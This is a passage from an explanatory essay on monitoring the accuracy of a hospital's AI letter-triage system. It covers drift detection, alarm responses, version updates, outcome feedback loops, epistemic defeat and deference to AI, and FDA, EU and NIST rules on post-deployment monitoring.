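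The count fits both explanations. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general result of this kind. Machine learning researchers distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't, from label shift, in which the base rate changes but urgent and routine letters each look the same as before. The same ungraded inputs can be compatible with both and imply a different error rate for each, so any method that gives the right estimate under one assumption will give a wrong one under the other.

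Every method of this sort relies on some assumption. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists several methods. One assumes covariate shift and requires users to specify roughly which features have changed, and another requires the frequency of each right answer. The paper's own method allows both these frequencies and a few features to change. None of these methods can detect a change in which answer is right for a given input. If a once harmless symptom became a warning sign, the letters and labels could look exactly as they did before while the system missed more urgent patients.

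*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes training a second model to predict where the first will go wrong. The second model can estimate the size of each error poorly, as long as it separates the cases with the largest errors from those with the smallest. But once the inputs change, nobody can be sure it still does this without new grades.

These methods are most useful for deciding when to grade more. In the example, the clinician could grade a random sample of 20 letters marked "urgent". She would expect about 15 correct labels under the first explanation and 5 under the second, so less than an hour of grading would probably show which explanation is right.

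### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the system's accuracy drops to 90% about once every two years. With the weekly rule, false alarms would be slightly more common than real ones, so the hospital shouldn't switch the system off at the first alarm. The clinician could grade 200 more of the latest letters, which takes almost seven hours at 2 minutes each. She would expect about 10 errors if accuracy is still 95% and 20 if it is 90%. If the hospital treated 15 or more errors as a real drop, it would be wrong at most about one time in ten.

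If the fall is real, the right response depends on its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alert shows that younger users are suddenly visiting fewer pages. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, they should retrain the model. If a fault is corrupting the data, they should fix the fault. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineers need other records, such as campaign dates and error logs, to find the cause. The hospital should likewise keep a dated list of new clinics, software updates and staff changes.

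While it looks for the cause, the hospital can check more labels. If accuracy has fallen to 90% on both urgent and routine letters, one "routine" label in 172 is wrong, up from one in 362. About 99.4% of "routine" labels are then still right, which is above the 98% the nurse needs before acting on them. But given how the hospital weighs errors, it should now check every "routine" label if a check takes no more than 5.7 minutes. Before the fall in accuracy, the limit was 2.7 minutes.

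If the extra errors are mostly on letters from one clinic, the hospital can sort that clinic's letters by hand and keep using the labels for the rest. It should suspend the system if fewer than 98% of "routine" labels are correct. That would happen if the system labelled every letter "routine", because 5% of those labels would be wrong even though overall accuracy hadn't changed.

The nurse has also accepted labels since the fall. If the alarm came after the average wait, there are about 1,000 of these labels, and they put about 860 letters in the routine pile, 5 of which are urgent. Rereading the pile at 2 minutes a letter takes 1,720 minutes, or 344 for each urgent letter found. The hospital counts a missed urgent letter as a loss of 980 minutes, so the review is worthwhile, at least for patients who are still waiting. The clinician should start with the most recent letters and work backwards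 past the estimated start of the fall, until errors are as rare as they used to be.

Besides creating extra grading, false alarms can cause "alert fatigue", which Leest and colleagues report among engineers when badly chosen limits produce too many alerts. A hospital that wants a very sensitive alarm should therefore make sure its first response is easy enough to carry out every time.

### How much of the record survives an update

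The hospital can carry over more of its record after an update than it might expect. Suppose the old version labelled 12,000 letters in a year. The clinician graded 2,600 of them and found 95% right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The hospital now runs the new version on all 12,000 letters, and the two versions disagree about 360. There are only two labels, so exactly one version is right about each of those. If $g$ is the number that only the new version gets right, $l$ the number that only the old one gets right and $N$ the total number of letters, then

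$$\text{accuracy of new version} = \text{accuracy of old version} + \frac{g-l}{N}$$

The clinician grades the 360 letters in 12 hours and finds that the new version is right on 240 and the old one on 120. The new version is therefore one percentage point more accurate on last year's letters, at about 96%, with much the same margin of error as before. This method works because the versions agree on most letters. It would be much less useful for a system that writes free text, since two versions would rarely write exactly the same thing.

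The calculation applies only to the system by itself and to last year's mix of letters. Because it gives a single average, it can also hide a loss on rare cases. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which further training on new data makes a model worse at something it had already learned, such as recognising a rare condition. Ten of the 120 letters that only the old version got right might describe the same uncommon illness.

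A fault is also more likely just after an update, so the hospital could make its alarm more sensitive for a while. If it restarts the CUSUM at 2 instead of 0, the average wait for an alarm after a fall to 90% drops from 4.1 weeks to 2.9, while the average time to a false alarm drops only from 154 weeks to 146.

### When acting on warnings makes a system look wrong

All these rules count an output as wrong when the clinician disagrees with it. If the hospital judged outputs by patient outcomes instead, a correct "urgent" label would look wrong whenever an early appointment prevented the illness.

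If early appointments prevented 60% of the illnesses they were meant to prevent, the system would seem to be about 92% accurate instead of 95%, and the weekly rule would give a false alarm about once in 11 weeks. It could be worse if the supplier retrained the system on those outcomes, because the system might learn that symptoms doctors treat successfully are harmless and label them "routine".

The hospital's response to an alarm can mislead it in a similar way. After an alarm, the nurse rereads more letters, so her final decisions improve even if the system doesn't. If the clinician graded only those decisions, the system would seem to have improved, and the nurse might go back to accepting its labels without reading the letters. The hospital should therefore save each label before the nurse can change it, and grade both the label and her decision.

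### Alarms as defeaters

In reliabilist terms, an alarm is an "undercutting" defeater, which is a reason to doubt the source of a belief rather than direct evidence that the belief is false. If the clinician rereads a letter marked "routine" and finds it urgent, her finding is a "rebutting" defeater, because it is direct evidence that the label is wrong.

Reliabilists have trouble explaining how either kind of defeat works. A nurse who ignores a false alarm, with no reason to think it false, is like Alice with her red vase. In both cases, a reliable process produced the person's beliefs, but they no longer seem justified. *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat* (Beddor 2015) examines what reliabilists can say about such cases.

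They could describe the process more narrowly, as accepting labels during an alarm. Beddor replies that people don't ordinarily classify processes this way, and that the description would have to give the right verdict in every similar case. It may not here. If 45% of alarms are real and each real one means accuracy has fallen to 90%, labels accepted during an alarm are right almost 93% of the time. That is above a 90% threshold, so the narrower description wouldn't explain what the nurse did wrong.

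Most reliabilists instead add a second condition, that nothing defeats the belief. They want to explain justification without using words like "reason" or "evidence", so they have to define defeat without those words too. Goldman said a belief is defeated if the person had an available reliable process that would have led them to give it up, but he didn't count gathering new evidence as such a process. So the nurse would probably still be justified if the alarm were in an email she hadn't opened, but she might not be if she had read it and forgotten.

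Beddor argues that this definition is wrong in both directions. In one example, Harry sees a tree and believes it is there. He is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would have advised at that time, and he would follow that advice if he thought of it. Harry therefore has a reliable process available that would make him stop believing in the tree. But he isn't thinking about Unger, and his belief seems perfectly justified.

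In the opposite case, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that the search is off. Clarence hates Victor so much that he can't believe anything Victor says. No process available to him would change his mind, so on Goldman's definition he is still justified. That seems wrong, because he has just heard good evidence against his belief.

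A nurse who could never believe a monitor's alarms, whatever the monitor's record, would be like Clarence. But Beddor adds that the case would be different if Clarence had good reason to think Victor unreliable. A nurse who ignores a monitor because nearly all its past alarms were false has such a reason. How strongly an alarm counts against the labels therefore depends on the monitor's record, so the hospital should keep that record.

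Beddor suggests that a belief is defeated when the person has a good enough reason to give it up, an idea he develops in *Reasons for Reliabilism*. This gives the right answer about both Harry and Clarence, but it uses the word "reason", which reliabilists had hoped to avoid. In his 2026 book, Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on how well a person's evidence supports a belief. The hospital can use his suggestion about defeat without waiting for philosophers to define "reason" in other terms, because it only needs to know when an alarm is a good reason for doubt.

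### One reason among others

An alarm can lead the nurse to stop using the labels, or just to change how much weight she gives them relative to what she notices herself. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses whether a user should weigh an AI system's output against other reasons at all. On the view he calls AI Preemptionism, the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view is based on the system's track record. If the system is right more often than the nurse, she will probably make the results worse by letting her own opinion count.

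Lange objects that the system's output may not reflect everything the nurse knows, and that its past success makes users assume that it does. Many systems also give no reasons and no sign of uncertainty, which makes their failures hard to notice. He proposes that users treat an output as one reason among others. They should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't use.

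An alarm is an example of the second situation, and it should affect how the nurse treats letters marked "routine". Suppose she notices a phrase in one of them that is four times as common in urgent letters as in routine ones, and that the system does not use. Before the alarm, 1 in 362 letters with that label was urgent, so the phrase raises the chance to about 1.1%, which is below the 2% at which she should offer an early appointment. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the same phrase raises the chance to 2.3%, and she should offer one.

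A nurse who followed Preemptionism would ignore the phrase in both cases. Lange's view seems better here, but the track-record argument still has some force, because experiments show that people often weigh advice badly. If the nurse greatly overestimated how much such phrases mean, she might do better to accept every label. The hospital can find out whether she would by grading the labels she changes.

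Lange accepts that few current systems meet his conditions, which are sustained accuracy in the system's own area, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to learn when there is reason to doubt it. The weekly grades are one such reliability check, but they help the nurse only if somebody tells her the results.

### What regulators require

Regulators require some companies to monitor their systems, but mostly let the companies set the pass marks. In the United States, the FDA normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the maker can introduce them. The maker of an AI device can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The maker proposes the pass marks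 in the plan, and the FDA decides whether to accept them. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, but the request imposes no duties.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

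The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far described the difficulties of monitoring instead of setting requirements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 experts from outside government. It lists performance baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, and how often to monitor as an open question. One participant complained that there was no clear plan for what to do after monitoring found an anomaly.

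None of the three sets a general minimum accuracy or a period over which to measure it. That is reasonable, because the right figures depend on how much harm an error does and how quickly the system changes. But a supplier can then promise "continuous monitoring" without saying how large a fall in accuracy it would detect, or how soon. Before relying on this promise, the hospital should ask how many outputs the supplier grades, how often its alarms are false, and how long it would take on average to detect a fall from 95% to 90%.
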